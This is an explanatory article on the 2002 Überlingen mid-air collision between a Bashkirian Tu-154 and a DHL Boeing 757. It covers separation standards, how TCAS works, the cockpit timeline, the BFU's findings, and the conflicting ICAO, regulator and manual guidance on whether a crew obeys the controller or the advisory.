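# The Überlingen mid-air collision and conflicting orders from a controller and a machine

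## How aircraft are kept apart, and the collision in outline

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner of the Russian carrier Bashkirian Airlines and a Boeing cargo jet of the courier company DHL collided over Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. In the last minute before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and the collision-avoidance device in their cockpit issued a command to climb. They obeyed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their own device's command to descend, so both aircraft descended.

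Each order came from a part of the air traffic system meant to prevent mid-air collisions. The way those parts fit together explains how the orders came to conflict.

### Separation and clearances

A controller's basic task is to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, either vertically or horizontally. This distance is called separation. Large passenger aircraft below 29,000 feet must be 1,000 feet apart vertically unless they are separated horizontally, according to *Separation standards*, a page for the public by Airservices Australia, that country's air navigation provider.

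The vertical rule works only if all altimeters agree. An altimeter measures air pressure, which changes with the weather, so crews in the cruise set their instruments to one standard pressure and fly at flight levels, which are heights in hundreds of feet on that setting. Flight level 360, written FL 360, is about 36,000 feet. Above FL 290, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, sets the minimum vertical gap at 2,000 feet, or 1,000 feet in airspace with reduced vertical separation, as the reference article *Separation Standards* explains. The smaller gap saves fuel and makes room for more traffic, and an ICAO panel concluded in 1988 that it was technically feasible, according to *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)*, a page by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The 1,000-foot minimum applied over Lake Constance in 2002.

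The main source for what happened that night is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau. The minimum horizontal separation at the Zurich control centre was normally 5 nautical miles, just over 9 kilometres. On the night of the accident it was 7 nautical miles, because technicians were working on the radar system and the controllers had to use it in a reduced state called fallback mode.

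Controllers keep aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are permissions to fly a given route at a given level. A crew may ask for a different clearance, as the Boeing's crew did that night. Their first clearance was for FL 320. They requested FL 360, and the controller agreed about four minutes later. But the BFU notes that a controller's instructions are in principle binding on the crew.

### From the planning strip to the pilots' eyes

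Several successive layers of protection keep aircraft apart, starting with planning. In Zurich, controllers had a paper strip for each flight, showing its route, levels and estimated times, about 20 minutes before the aircraft entered the centre's airspace. The planning controller was supposed to compare the strips and warn the radar controller if two flights would come too close where their routes crossed. The radar controller watched the aircraft on a screen and gave them instructions. On the night of the accident, one controller was doing both jobs. The strips for the Tupolev and the Boeing had no crossing point in common, so the controller could have found the conflict only by comparing them with the radar picture.

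Controllers have a backup alarm called the short-term conflict alert. A ground computer projects the tracks of aircraft forward and warns the controller if they will come too close. Zurich's system normally gave a visual warning two minutes before a pair of aircraft would come within 6.5 nautical miles horizontally and, in airspace with reduced vertical separation, 750 feet vertically. The visual warning was unavailable in the fallback mode.

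The next layer is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a device aboard the aircraft that works without help from the ground. Guidance published by the FAA (2022) describes the ground and airborne alarms as last resorts that come into play "in cascade", with the airborne alarm used only if the controller and the ground alarm have failed.

The last safeguard is the pilots' eyesight, which helps very little at night and at cruising speed. The Tupolev and the Boeing were closing at just over 700 knots, or about 22 kilometres a minute. An object on a collision course hardly appears to grow until the last few seconds. When the Tupolev's crew first reported seeing the other aircraft, 56 seconds before the impact, it was some 20 kilometres away. The BFU calculated that it looked about as big as something 1.5 millimetres across seen at arm's length or slightly farther away. Eight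 seconds before the impact, the equivalent size was about 10 millimetres. In practice the crews saw lights in the dark and had no reference for judging the other aircraft's height or path. The BFU concluded that neither crew could have avoided the collision by eye, and that the right-of-way rules, under which one of two converging aircraft gives way, had no practical significance in this case.

### What TCAS does

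A TCAS unit sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer ground radar. From the replies it computes their range, bearing, height and rate of approach, out to 40 nautical miles ahead. Every second it recalculates how long remains until the closest point of approach. (ICAO calls the general type of device ACAS, for airborne collision avoidance system.)

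If the projected gap is too small, two kinds of warning can follow. The first is a traffic advisory, which at high altitude comes about 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. A synthetic voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow. This advisory requires no manoeuvre. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the FAA's case study of the accident, explains that the crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, because the display is too imprecise to steer by. The second warning, a resolution advisory, comes at about 35 seconds and commands the crew to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but never to turn. For a plain "climb, climb", the crew should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet a minute. Later resolution advisories can strengthen the first one or reverse its direction.

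When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. This coordination is the system's strength, but it also means that disobeying an advisory is very dangerous, because a crew that moves against its own advisory is heading in the direction the other crew has been told to go.

TCAS does not take a controller's clearance as an input, as the article *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* points out, so a unit can issue "climb" to a crew that has just received an order to descend. Zurich had no automatic link to show a controller that an advisory was in force. He depended on the crew to report it by radio, when they were busy and someone else might be speaking on the frequency.

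Controllers measure separation in miles and feet, while TCAS thresholds depend mainly on the seconds left before the aircraft are closest. *Overview of ACAS II* (2014), a presentation by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, states that the system is only for avoiding collisions and does not warn of a loss of separation. At Überlingen, the advisories came when the aircraft were still 7.11 nautical miles apart. They would still have been separated under the ordinary 5-mile rule, and were only just about to lose separation under the 7-mile rule in force that night. When aircraft close that fast, TCAS can act before separation is formally lost, and in the same few seconds as a controller's late correction, so the two layers of protection do not always act in sequence.

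In 2002 pilots had to carry out an advisory by hand. They switched off the autopilot and pushed or pulled the control column until the needle of the vertical speed indicator moved from a red arc into a green one. Some Airbus aircraft can now fly an advisory automatically, but neither aircraft at Überlingen could.

TCAS was also fairly new in Europe. The United States had required it since 30 December 1993 on civil aircraft with more than 30 seats. Europe followed on 1 January 2000, for aircraft with more than 30 seats or a take-off mass above 15,000 kilograms, and the last exemptions expired on 30 September 2001, nine months before the accident. (The current EU rule, on EUR-Lex, has lower thresholds of 5,700 kilograms or 19 passengers and allows a newer system, ACAS Xa, as an alternative.) Russia did not require TCAS for domestic flights. Bashkirian Airlines fitted it only to aircraft that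 flew to regions where it was compulsory, so its pilots had little practice with it.

### The accident

The Tupolev, a Tu-154M operating as Bashkirian Airlines flight 2937, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers, most of them children, and a crew of nine. The Boeing, a 757 operating as DHL flight 611, had left Bergamo for Brussels with two pilots. Both were at FL 360 in German airspace delegated to the Zurich centre of Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, and their tracks crossed at right angles, the Tupolev heading west and the Boeing north. At 21:34:49 UTC, 43 seconds before the impact, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend to FL 350. As the transmission ended, TCAS issued a "climb" advisory in the Tupolev and a "descend" advisory in the Boeing. The Tupolev's pilot in command, an instructor in the right-hand seat, kept to the controller's order and the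 Boeing's captain followed the advisory, so both aircraft descended, at much the same rate. They collided at 34,890 feet at 21:35:32 UTC (23:35 local time). The Boeing's tail fin struck the Tupolev's left wing and fuselage. The Tupolev broke up in the air, the Boeing crashed a few kilometres away, and nobody survived.

Neither aircraft had a technical fault. Both carried the same model of TCAS, and the BFU found no sign of a malfunction in either unit. All the pilots held valid licences and were in good health. EUROCONTROL specialists ran a simulation and confirmed that the warnings had followed the system's design, and that the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

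### The causes the BFU named

The BFU divided the causes into immediate and systemic ones. It named two immediate causes:

- Air traffic control did not notice in time that the aircraft were about to lose separation, and it instructed the Tupolev to descend when it could no longer ensure the prescribed separation from the Boeing.
- The Tupolev's crew followed the instruction to descend, and went on doing so after TCAS had issued an advisory to climb. The manoeuvre was contrary to the advisory.

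The systemic causes were three:

- The integration of TCAS into the aviation system was insufficient and did not correspond in all points with the philosophy behind the device. ICAO's regulations, and as a result those of national authorities and the instructions of the manufacturer and the airlines, were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".
- Skyguide's management and quality assurance did not ensure that controllers continuously staffed all open workstations during the night.
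- The same management and quality assurance had for years tolerated an arrangement in which, when traffic was light at night, one controller worked and the other went to rest.

The first immediate cause was that the controller ordered the Tupolev to descend too late to preserve separation. The horizontal distance between the aircraft fell below 7 nautical miles at 21:34:56, so the Tupolev should have been 1,000 feet lower by then. An airliner at that height normally descends at about 1,000 feet a minute, so the controller would have had to speak by 21:33:49 at the latest. He spoke exactly one minute after that. If the Boeing had stayed level, a descent by the Tupolev alone could still have opened a gap between them and prevented a collision.

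German law makes preventing future accidents the sole objective of an accident investigation, and the BFU states on its report's opening pages that it does not assign blame or liability. A "cause" in the report is therefore not a finding of fault. The BFU did not rank the five causes or say how much each contributed. The first systemic cause, that the rules pilots depended on were muddled, gives context for the second immediate cause, which looks like a verdict against the Tupolev's pilots when read alone.

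The FAA is more favourable to the pilots. It concludes that both crews followed procedures as they had been trained to, and that the accident resulted from the difference in their training. This treats the crews a little too evenly, because the Tupolev's manual described the controller as the main protection against collision but also prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory. The instructor could not follow both passages.

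The dispute since then has largely been about which order a crew should obey when two conflict. Some say the advisory must always prevail. Others say the pilot in command must make the final decision, because any device can be wrong or lack some fact that a person has. Some would rather have the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, so that the crew has no choice to make. At Überlingen, the instructor had to choose only because a controller had overlooked two aircraft at the same level for more than four minutes and then had no way of seeing what TCAS had commanded.

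## The final minute in the two cockpits

The instructor decided within a few seconds to follow the controller's order, though one of the four other men in the cockpit disagreed. Voice and data recorders, radio recordings and radar tracks allow a reconstruction of the final minute almost to the second. The best evidence of the aircraft's relative movements came from a memory chip in the Tupolev's TCAS unit, which the BFU team read out at the manufacturer's in August 2002. Impact and fire had destroyed the Boeing's unit, but each unit stores data about the other aircraft, so the Tupolev's chip also held the Boeing's heights and vertical speeds.

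*Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) gives a more detailed timeline than the BFU's summary chronology, covering both crews and the controller. All three viewpoints are necessary because nobody in either cockpit or in Zurich knew what the other two parties were doing.

The table below gives the main events. Most of the distances, heights and vertical speeds are TCAS readings taken within a second of the time shown. Heights and vertical speeds are rounded to the nearest hundred. The TCAS unit stored heights in steps of 128 feet, so a gap of about 100 feet between the two aircraft may not be real.

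| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Tupolev: feet (feet a minute) | Boeing: feet (feet a minute) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:33:18 | about 27 | 36,000 (level) | 36,000 (level) | Tupolev crew notice the Boeing on their TCAS display |
| 21:34:36 | 11.2 | 36,000 (level) | 36,000 (level) | Tupolev's commander reports it in sight, with a height difference of zero |
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | 36,000 (level) | 36,000 (level) | Traffic advisories in both cockpits |
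| 21:34:49 | 8.3 | 36,000 (level) | 36,000 (level) | Controller begins his order to the Tupolev to descend to FL 350 |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | 36,000 (level) | 36,000 (level) | Order ends; "climb" in the Tupolev, "descend" in the Boeing |
| 21:34:59 | 6.3 | 36,000 (−500) | 36,000 (level) | Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS has ordered a climb |
| 21:35:03 | 5.5 | 35,800 (−1,100) | 36,000 (−400) | Controller repeats his order |
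| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | 35,700 (−1,900) | 35,800 (−1,500) | "Increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 21:35:13 | 3.5 | 35,600 (−2,000) | 35,700 (−2,000) | Controller reports traffic at "2 o'clock" |
| 21:35:19 | 2.3 | 35,300 (−2,400) | 35,500 (−2,600) | Boeing's crew radio "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | 35,200 (−1,900) | 35,200 (−2,400) | "Increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | 34,890 (−1,800) | 34,890 (−2,400) | Collision |

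### The men in the Tupolev

The pilot flying the Tupolev sat on the left. He was 52, had about 12,000 flying hours and normally commanded the aircraft. On this flight he was under supervision, because Bashkirian Airlines classed Barcelona as an airport in mountainous terrain and its pilots had to make at least two flights there with an instructor. This was his second. The instructor, on the right, was the airline's chief pilot. He was 40 and had 8,500 hours. The airline's documents listed the pilot on the left as in command, but the Russian aviation ministry's listed the instructor, and the BFU sided with the ministry.

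The navigator sat between the pilots and slightly behind them, and the flight engineer sat behind the instructor. The fifth man, a copilot with nearly 8,000 flying hours, sat behind the commander. He would normally have been second in command, but with the instructor aboard he had no duties on this flight.

The Tupolev crew saw the Boeing on their TCAS display at 21:33:18, more than two minutes before the collision, coming from the left. Everyone except the flight engineer discussed its position and level. At 21:34:36 the commander said that he had it in sight, and then that the display "indicates zero", meaning that the Boeing was at their own height. The controller first mentioned other traffic 13 seconds later.

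The BFU disapproves of this use of the display because it does not consider TCAS a tool for working out the traffic situation, and no procedure existed for using it that way. But the crew's watchfulness helps explain what they did next. By the time of the traffic advisory they knew that an aircraft was approaching at their level. The BFU assumes that they expected to have to avoid it, and they were waiting for an order to descend.

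### An order and an advisory in the same second

The controller took nearly eight seconds to deliver his first order, which told the crew to descend to FL 350 and "expedite" because of crossing traffic. Before he had finished, the instructor told the commander to descend, at 21:34:54 according to the FAA timeline. Two seconds later the commander pushed the control column forward, the autopilot's pitch control disengaged and the engines' thrust decreased. At that moment TCAS issued "climb, climb".

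TCAS assigned the advisories based on a height difference of about 50 feet. The Tupolev was higher, so its advisory was to climb, because TCAS avoids sending aircraft through each other's level.

The instructor acted on the controller's order to descend, the only order he had at the time. TCAS's order to climb came when the nose was already going down, and to obey it he would have had to reverse a manoeuvre he had just commanded himself. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

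Three seconds after the advisory, the copilot objected, "It says 'climb'." The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" Nobody had yet acknowledged the controller's order, and the BFU attributes this silence to the disagreement in the cockpit. Hearing no reply, the controller repeated the order more emphatically at 21:35:03. This time the instructor answered at once, and the discussion of the advisory stopped.

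The commander's thinking is harder to establish. At 21:35:02 he pulled the control column back, and for a few seconds the descent stopped getting steeper. The BFU considered whether he was responding late to the advisory or to the copilot's remark, but concluded that he was only adjusting a descent he had begun rather sharply. A second later somebody, probably the instructor, pulled the thrust levers further back, and at 21:35:05 the commander pushed the column forward again. The flight data fit a brief hesitation and a routine correction equally well, and the commander said nothing to show which it was.

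While the controller was talking, the navigator said that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them. If he was right, that was a reason not to descend, but the crew kept descending. The BFU assumes that from the first advisory until the collision, the needle of the vertical speed indicator stayed in the red arc, which marked the vertical speeds to avoid under the TCAS advisory.

At 21:35:13 the controller told them that the traffic was at their "2 o'clock", ahead and to the right, when the Boeing was actually at 10 o'clock, ahead and to the left. He may have mixed up left and right. The instructor apparently searched on the wrong side, and nine seconds before the collision he was still asking where the other aircraft was. The copilot told him that it was on the left.

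The same message placed the Boeing at FL 360, although it had already descended some 300 or 400 feet. Zurich's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and the update at 21:35:12 showed the Boeing at FL 359, within the normal tolerance for level flight. The report of traffic at FL 360 gave the Tupolev's crew one more reason to believe they were right to descend.

While the instructor was looking outside, he was not monitoring the commander's flying, which was also his job, and he did not call out that they were approaching FL 350. The commander began to ease out of the descent at 35,100 feet, about five seconds before the collision, too late to level off at FL 350 as the controller had instructed. The aircraft collided 110 feet below that level.

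At 21:35:24 TCAS issued "increase climb". Only the copilot reacted, saying again that it was ordering a climb. The BFU thinks he alone understood how important the advisory was.

### Why the instructor kept descending

The BFU offers three possible reasons for the instructor's decision:

- He had high expectations of air traffic control and was not inclined to question an instruction from Zurich.
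- He had reservations about TCAS, and about whether an advisory entitled him to depart from a controller's instruction.
- He did not know the system well enough to realise that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory.

The BFU could not say which of these reasons applied, or whether all of them did. The instructor's one recorded explanation, that the controller was guiding them down, fits the first reason most directly. But a pilot who distrusted TCAS, or who did not know that its advisories came in pairs, might have said the same. Nobody in the cockpit remarked that the other aircraft was probably being told to descend. They may not have known this, or may not have had time to think of it.

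The BFU also believes that the crew took the controller's order as an emergency manoeuvre to prevent a collision, when he meant it to restore separation. His tone was urgent and he twice referred to other traffic. From the instructor's point of view, a controller with radar had seen the danger and found a way to avoid it. The BFU lists the descent as an immediate cause of the accident, but writes that it is understandable that the instructor thought his decision correct.

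Rank made the instructor's decision harder to challenge. The BFU describes the "authority gradient" in the Tupolev's cockpit, or how much seniority affects who gets heard, as "reasonably steep" in general and "observably steep" once the instructor had committed the aircraft to the descent. He consulted nobody, and his manner may have made the others less willing to press their doubts. The copilot, who was outranked by the instructor and had no official part in the flight, spoke up, but not forcefully enough to make him reconsider. The BFU could not, however, determine in detail how the instructor's presence had affected the crew's performance.

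Many airlines address this problem with crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question decisions. Of the Tupolev's crew, only the commander and the instructor had taken such a course, and the instructor was qualified to teach it. The course evidently did not keep the instructor from deciding alone, though he had only a few seconds to consult anyone.

The Russian TCAS training programme provided for 40 hours of classroom instruction and 8 hours of practice in an aircraft on the ground. Everyone in the cockpit except the flight engineer had completed it and passed the test. The airline had no simulator with TCAS, so neither pilot had practised responding to an advisory in one, and the airline said that they had never received an advisory in flight. In the first half of 2002, the commander had made 12 flights abroad in aircraft with TCAS and the instructor had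 made 4.

The Boeing's pilots had also taken a written test, but they had then practised responding to advisories in a simulator, and the captain had repeated the exercise during a check a week before the accident. Such practice teaches pilots to respond correctly under stress, and the BFU regards the lack of it as a disadvantage for the Tupolev's crew. It might not have been enough, because the exercises at the Boeing's operator, which were typical of the industry, never included a controller's order that contradicted the advisory. The Tupolev copilot's wish to climb is also evidence that training was only part of the explanation, since he had completed the same programme as the instructor, without a simulator. The airline's manual contained contradictory passages and did not give either man a clear answer.

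### The captain alone in the Boeing

The Boeing's captain was 47 and had flown almost 12,000 hours. The copilot was 34 and had flown 6,600, though only 176 of them on this type of aircraft. They had flown together throughout June, and the BFU describes a relaxed cockpit in which the captain's authority was never in doubt but the copilot could use his own judgement.

The copilot was flying until 21:34:30, when he handed over to the captain and went to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit. The Tupolev was then 13.6 nautical miles away. It would have appeared on their display if they had selected the longest range, 16 miles, but the BFU could not find out which range they were using. Procedures did not require them to watch the display, and the copilot would hardly have left his seat if he had seen another aircraft approaching. The traffic advisory came at 21:34:42.

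When the "descend" advisory followed, the captain disconnected the autopilot within about two seconds, pushed the column forward and reduced thrust. He reached the required descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute after roughly 12 seconds. That would be slow by the FAA's account of the expected response, in which crews reach this rate within five seconds. The manufacturer's manual, on which the BFU relies, allows five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. The captain also pushed more gently than the designers assumed, changing the load on the aircraft by about 0.1 g where the procedure called for 0.25 g. The BFU nevertheless found his response correct and the time he took adequate. At 21:35:10 TCAS issued "increase descent", and he complied, reaching about 2,600 feet a minute.

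The Boeing's captain could have heard the controller order the Tupolev to descend, because both aircraft were on the same frequency. But the "descend" advisory sounded in his cockpit during the last second of the controller's first order. The BFU thinks it highly probable that he immediately turned his attention to the advisory and never worked out what the order to the other aircraft meant for him. The copilot might have worked it out, but he was returning to his seat without a headset on, looking for the traffic. He was seated with his headset on only by 21:35:10, when the controller had already given his order twice.

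### The call that the controller missed

Only the Boeing's crew could tell the controller that they were leaving FL 360, and they did so 23 seconds after the advisory. The frequency was free for the first few seconds, but the captain was doing the work of two pilots and had to fly the manoeuvre first. From 21:35:03 the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency, and the Boeing's pilots called as soon as it was clear. The BFU considers the delay too long in general, but accepts that the crew called at the earliest opportunity.

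By then the controller had stopped watching the two aircraft. He had heard the Tupolev's crew acknowledge his order and had seen on the radar label that their descent had begun, so he believed the conflict was over. A delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, which he had not expected, was calling him on another frequency, and he had to move to the next workstation to answer it. He was using loudspeakers and table microphones because a headset was no use for operating the radios at two workstations.

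Both of the Boeing's pilots began the call together at 21:35:19, so the first part was unintelligible. The copilot finished the message alone, but his words coincided with a transmission from the Airbus that came in at the controller's new position. The pilots also gave the wrong call sign, "Dilmun six hundred" instead of "Dilmun six one one". "Dilmun six hundred" was the Brussels–Bahrain flight that they regularly flew. The BFU attributes the slip to habit and stress and does not list it among the reasons the controller missed the call.

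The BFU doubts that the controller could have worked out and transmitted an instruction in the remaining thirteen seconds, even if he had understood at once that both aircraft were descending. The radar gave him no better chance, because the first picture to show the Boeing clearly below its level appeared at 21:35:24. When he turned back to the two aircraft, the Tupolev was a red point on the screen, which meant its radar signal had been lost. He called its crew three times, starting at 21:36:01.

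The "TCAS descent" call also went out on the Tupolev's frequency. It was the first transmission from the Boeing that the Tupolev's crew could have heard, because the Boeing's pilots had not spoken to Zurich since the Tupolev joined the channel five minutes earlier. None of the five men reacted. The BFU suggests that they either could not make it out or were under too much stress to grasp what it meant.

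### Lights in the dark

Men in both cockpits could see the other aircraft, but this gave neither crew a usable warning. The Tupolev's copilot apparently kept the Boeing in view after the commander first reported it. The Boeing's copilot said "traffic right there" at 21:35:05, 27 seconds before the collision. Visibility was good, with stars but no moon, and both aircraft had flashing or anti-collision lights.

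Pilots judge whether another aircraft is a threat largely by its movement across the window. If it drifts steadily sideways, up or down, the two aircraft will miss each other. On a collision course it hardly moves, and a light that stays in one place does not look alarming. During the last minute, the Boeing stayed between about 31 and 46 degrees to the left of the Tupolev's nose. From the Boeing, the Tupolev was 36 to 39 degrees to the right until the last half-minute, when it shifted to about 45.

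Height was also hard to judge, with nothing in the dark to measure against. Because the two aircraft were descending at similar rates, each crew would have seen the other's lights stay at almost the same height relative to their own aircraft. This made it almost impossible to see that both were descending, which was what made the situation deadly. The Tupolev's crew could tell from the colour of the Boeing's position lights that its right wing was towards them, and therefore roughly which way it was heading, but not which aircraft would reach the crossing point first.

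The remaining clue to distance was the other aircraft's apparent size. At a closing speed of about 710 knots, that size grew rapidly only in the last few seconds, when a large aircraft no longer had time to change its path by much.

The Boeing's copilot urged the captain to descend 21 seconds after saying that he could see the traffic, and he called "descend hard" only two seconds before the impact. At about that moment the captain pushed the control column fully forward. A second later the Tupolev's commander abruptly pulled his control column back, and the thrust levers went fully forward. Both pilots were now doing what TCAS had ordered more than half a minute earlier, but the Tupolev was still descending when the aircraft collided.

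## What pilots and controllers were told before July 2002

ICAO's rules of the air and its operating procedures for pilots did not settle what a crew should do if a controller ordered a descent and TCAS ordered a climb. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) makes the broader claim that ICAO's regulations were "silent on the subject", while those of the United States clearly told pilots to follow TCAS. On this view, Americans who blamed the Russian pilots were unfair. But ICAO had elsewhere warned pilots not to manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, and in 1997 it had circulated training guidance that answered the question directly.

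### ICAO's rules for pilots

ICAO's publications differ in how binding they are. The annexes to its founding convention contain Standards, which member states must apply unless they notify ICAO that their own rules differ. The more detailed Procedures for Air Navigation Services (PANS) rank below the Standards, and guidance material is not binding. National authorities base their rules on these documents, and airlines then write manuals for their crews. The BFU points out that a crew would know only the published TCAS material that had reached their company's manuals and courses. Pilots could therefore be given different interpretations of an ambiguous ICAO text.

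Under the right-of-way paragraph of Annex 2, the Rules of the Air, the pilot in command remained responsible for taking such action "as will best avert collision", including manoeuvres based on an advisory. A crew could therefore depart from the right-of-way rules to follow TCAS. But Annex 2 gave a pilot with two opposite orders no way to tell which would best avert a collision. The BFU criticises it for not making clear what a pilot had to do when an advisory came.

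PANS-OPS, ICAO's procedures for aircraft operations, had a chapter on using TCAS. (It is Doc 8168, which the BFU report misprints in several places as 8186.) ICAO wrote that the information from TCAS was "intended to assist pilots", and that nothing in the procedures should prevent pilots in command from exercising "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. Pilots who deviated from a controller's instruction because of an advisory had to notify the controller as soon as practicable and return to the instruction promptly afterwards. ICAO thus assumed that a crew might disobey a controller to follow TCAS, but did not require them to. The BFU objects that this left pilots a freedom that the design of TCAS does not allow, and that the chapter did not deal with an advisory and a controller's order arriving together.

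ICAO gave its plainest warning in Annex 10, in a volume on surveillance radar and collision avoidance systems. It wrote that manoeuvres opposite to an advisory could reduce the vertical gap and "therefore must be avoided", particularly when both aircraft had coordinated advisories. *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), an ICAO letter to member states, makes clear that this was only guidance, despite the word "must". The BFU found the warning adequately worded but poorly placed, because Annex 10 consists mainly of technical specifications. It would have put the warning in Annex 2 or PANS-OPS.

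Under this warning against doing the opposite of a TCAS instruction, a crew in the Tupolev's position, told by TCAS to climb and by the controller to descend, could not obey the controller. They could climb or stay level. A pilot could work this out, but he would have had to know the warning and draw the conclusion himself.

### ICAO's rules for controllers

Under PANS-ATM, the procedures for air traffic management, controllers had to treat aircraft with TCAS the same as aircraft without it, and to disregard the device when preventing collisions. This changed only when a pilot reported a manoeuvre in response to an advisory. The controller then had to stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reported returning to the clearance, but could still give information about other traffic. Once an aircraft had left its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller was also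 no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

These rules protected only a crew that was following its advisory and had managed to report it, so they did not help the Tupolev's crew, who were not following theirs. They also gave the Zurich controller no reason to hold back when he repeated his order, because nobody had yet told him of an advisory. Even if he had heard the Boeing's "TCAS descent" call, the rule would have required him to leave the Boeing's flight path alone but would not have covered what to do about the Tupolev.

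### The answer in the training guidance

On 8 August 1997 ICAO sent its member states a set of proposed training objectives for pilots. One part listed 14 things that a pilot had to demonstrate in responding to advisories. The twelfth was that a pilot who received conflicting instructions from a controller and from TCAS at the same time should follow TCAS, which is almost exactly the situation that arose over Überlingen. The eighth was that a pilot who had decided not to follow an advisory was still not to change vertical speed in the opposite direction.

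The objectives also explained that if a crew does not respond to its advisory, it loses its own protection and restricts the choices open to the other aircraft's TCAS, which then works less well than if the first aircraft had carried no TCAS. Airlines had to specify when a crew could disregard an advisory rather than leave this to the crew's discretion. Training was to demonstrate what happens when a pilot manoeuvres the wrong way.

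All this was much clearer than the rules themselves, but the BFU says it partly contradicted the "full authority" that PANS-OPS gave pilots.

The BFU also confuses two letters. It lists ICAO letter AN 11/19-02/82 among documents published before the accident, and elsewhere dates it 8 August 1997. That letter is actually dated 30 August 2002, two months after the collision, and has the 1997 training objectives attached. States therefore had the guidance before the accident, but not the later letter's urgent request to check that airlines' manuals stressed it. ICAO wrote the 2002 letter after the Japanese report on a near-collision in January 2001. It explained that the twelfth objective was needed because a controller may not know about an advisory and may issue an instruction contrary to it. The letter lists eight ICAO texts on the subject, but describes only the twelfth objective as guidance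 on conflicting orders.

### Clearer texts that bound neither operator

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), an association of European regulators, repeated the twelfth objective almost word for word in its Leaflet 11 of 1998. In the leaflet, the JAA told pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. But the leaflet had no legal significance for either aircraft, because neither Russia nor Bahrain was a JAA member. The Boeing was registered in Bahrain, and its operator, part of the DHL group, held its operating certificate there.

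In the United States, the FAA issued circular AC 120-55B in October 2001. It recommended that the pilot flying respond to an advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, or the crew definitely had the other aircraft in sight and could keep clear of it. A contrary order from a controller was not an exception. Under the circular, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility" for the outcome. The BFU considers the circular clear and unambiguous, but such circulars contain recommendations, and this one had no legal effect on a Russian or Bahraini aircraft.

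Guidance can still influence pilots through their training. The Boeing's operator based its TCAS course on the FAA circular. The Russian authorities based theirs on a 1997 EUROCONTROL document, which the BFU considers consistent with ICAO's training objectives. Both crews' courses were therefore nominally based on the clearer guidance.

European specialists already knew that controllers sometimes gave orders that contradicted an advisory. In *ACAS Bulletin*, Law (2002) urged all flight crews to follow advisories. Law managed EUROCONTROL's ACAS programme and was preparing the bulletin when the collision happened. In the bulletin's first case, which involved two aircraft at FL 70, a controller gave an avoiding instruction that contradicted an advisory.

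### The Tupolev manual

The most important document for the instructor was the flight operations manual for the Tu-154M. The BFU quotes several passages on TCAS, from pages dated between December 1999 and March 2001:

- The most important means of avoiding collisions were the crew's lookout and the correct execution of all the controller's instructions. TCAS was "an additional instrument".
- The crew should follow the vertical manoeuvres that TCAS commanded "if it is necessary". The final decision lay with the pilot in command, but manoeuvring opposite to TCAS could lead to a collision.
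- In all phases of flight, the crew should follow the advisories.
- A table gave the response to "climb, climb" in a column headed "Recommendation to the crew".
- Before following an advisory, the crew had to get contact with the conflicting traffic. Manoeuvres contrary to the advisory were prohibited.

The first passage favoured the controller most, but its exact meaning is uncertain in English because the BFU report translates it in different ways. In one version, air traffic control is the "main and major condition of collision avoidance". This ranks the controller first in general, but does not settle what a pilot should do once an advisory has sounded. In another version, air traffic control is the basic system, and TCAS will help the crew "in case of no link with ATC". If TCAS is for crews who have lost contact with the ground, a pilot who has a controller on the radio may well conclude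 that he should follow the controller's instructions.

The translation of the prohibition also matters. In one place the BFU translates it as saying that a crew may not "initiate" a manoeuvre contrary to the advisory. The instructor could have said that he did not break this rule, because he ordered the descent two seconds before TCAS issued "climb". The Russian sentence, which the BFU also prints, makes this defence weaker. It literally forbids crews to carry out commands opposite to those the system issues, which covers continuing a descent as well as starting one. In flight, an opposite command would most likely come from a controller.

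The BFU describes the manual inconsistently. It writes that following an advisory was not mandatory and that the controller had the highest priority, but also that the manual clearly prohibited manoeuvring against one. The best reading is that the manual did not firmly oblige the instructor to climb, but did forbid him to keep descending. It gave him reasons to trust the controller over the device, but did not permit him to fly against an advisory. The passages can be reconciled by giving the specific prohibition precedence over the general ranking, but the instructor had only a few seconds to work that out.

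### "Backup" and the Boeing's manuals

The manufacturer's *Pilots Guide*, which the Russian training centre used for the Tupolev's crew, called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control and to pilots' lookout. A backup can be something used when the main system is absent, or something that takes over when the main system is present but has failed. TCAS is meant to work in the second way, but the BFU thought readers could take the word to mean that the controller had priority.

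But the guide also required pilots to follow an advisory that was inconsistent with their current clearance, without delaying or modifying their response, unless they invoked "Emergency Pilot Authority". This rule was firmer than anything in Annex 2 or PANS-OPS, and the guide was available in Russian. The rule's weakness was that it referred to a clearance, which might simply be permission to cruise at FL 360. A pilot could see an urgent new order about the same traffic as something different, since the controller was evidently dealing with the danger himself. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation also used the word "backup", while requiring immediate responses.

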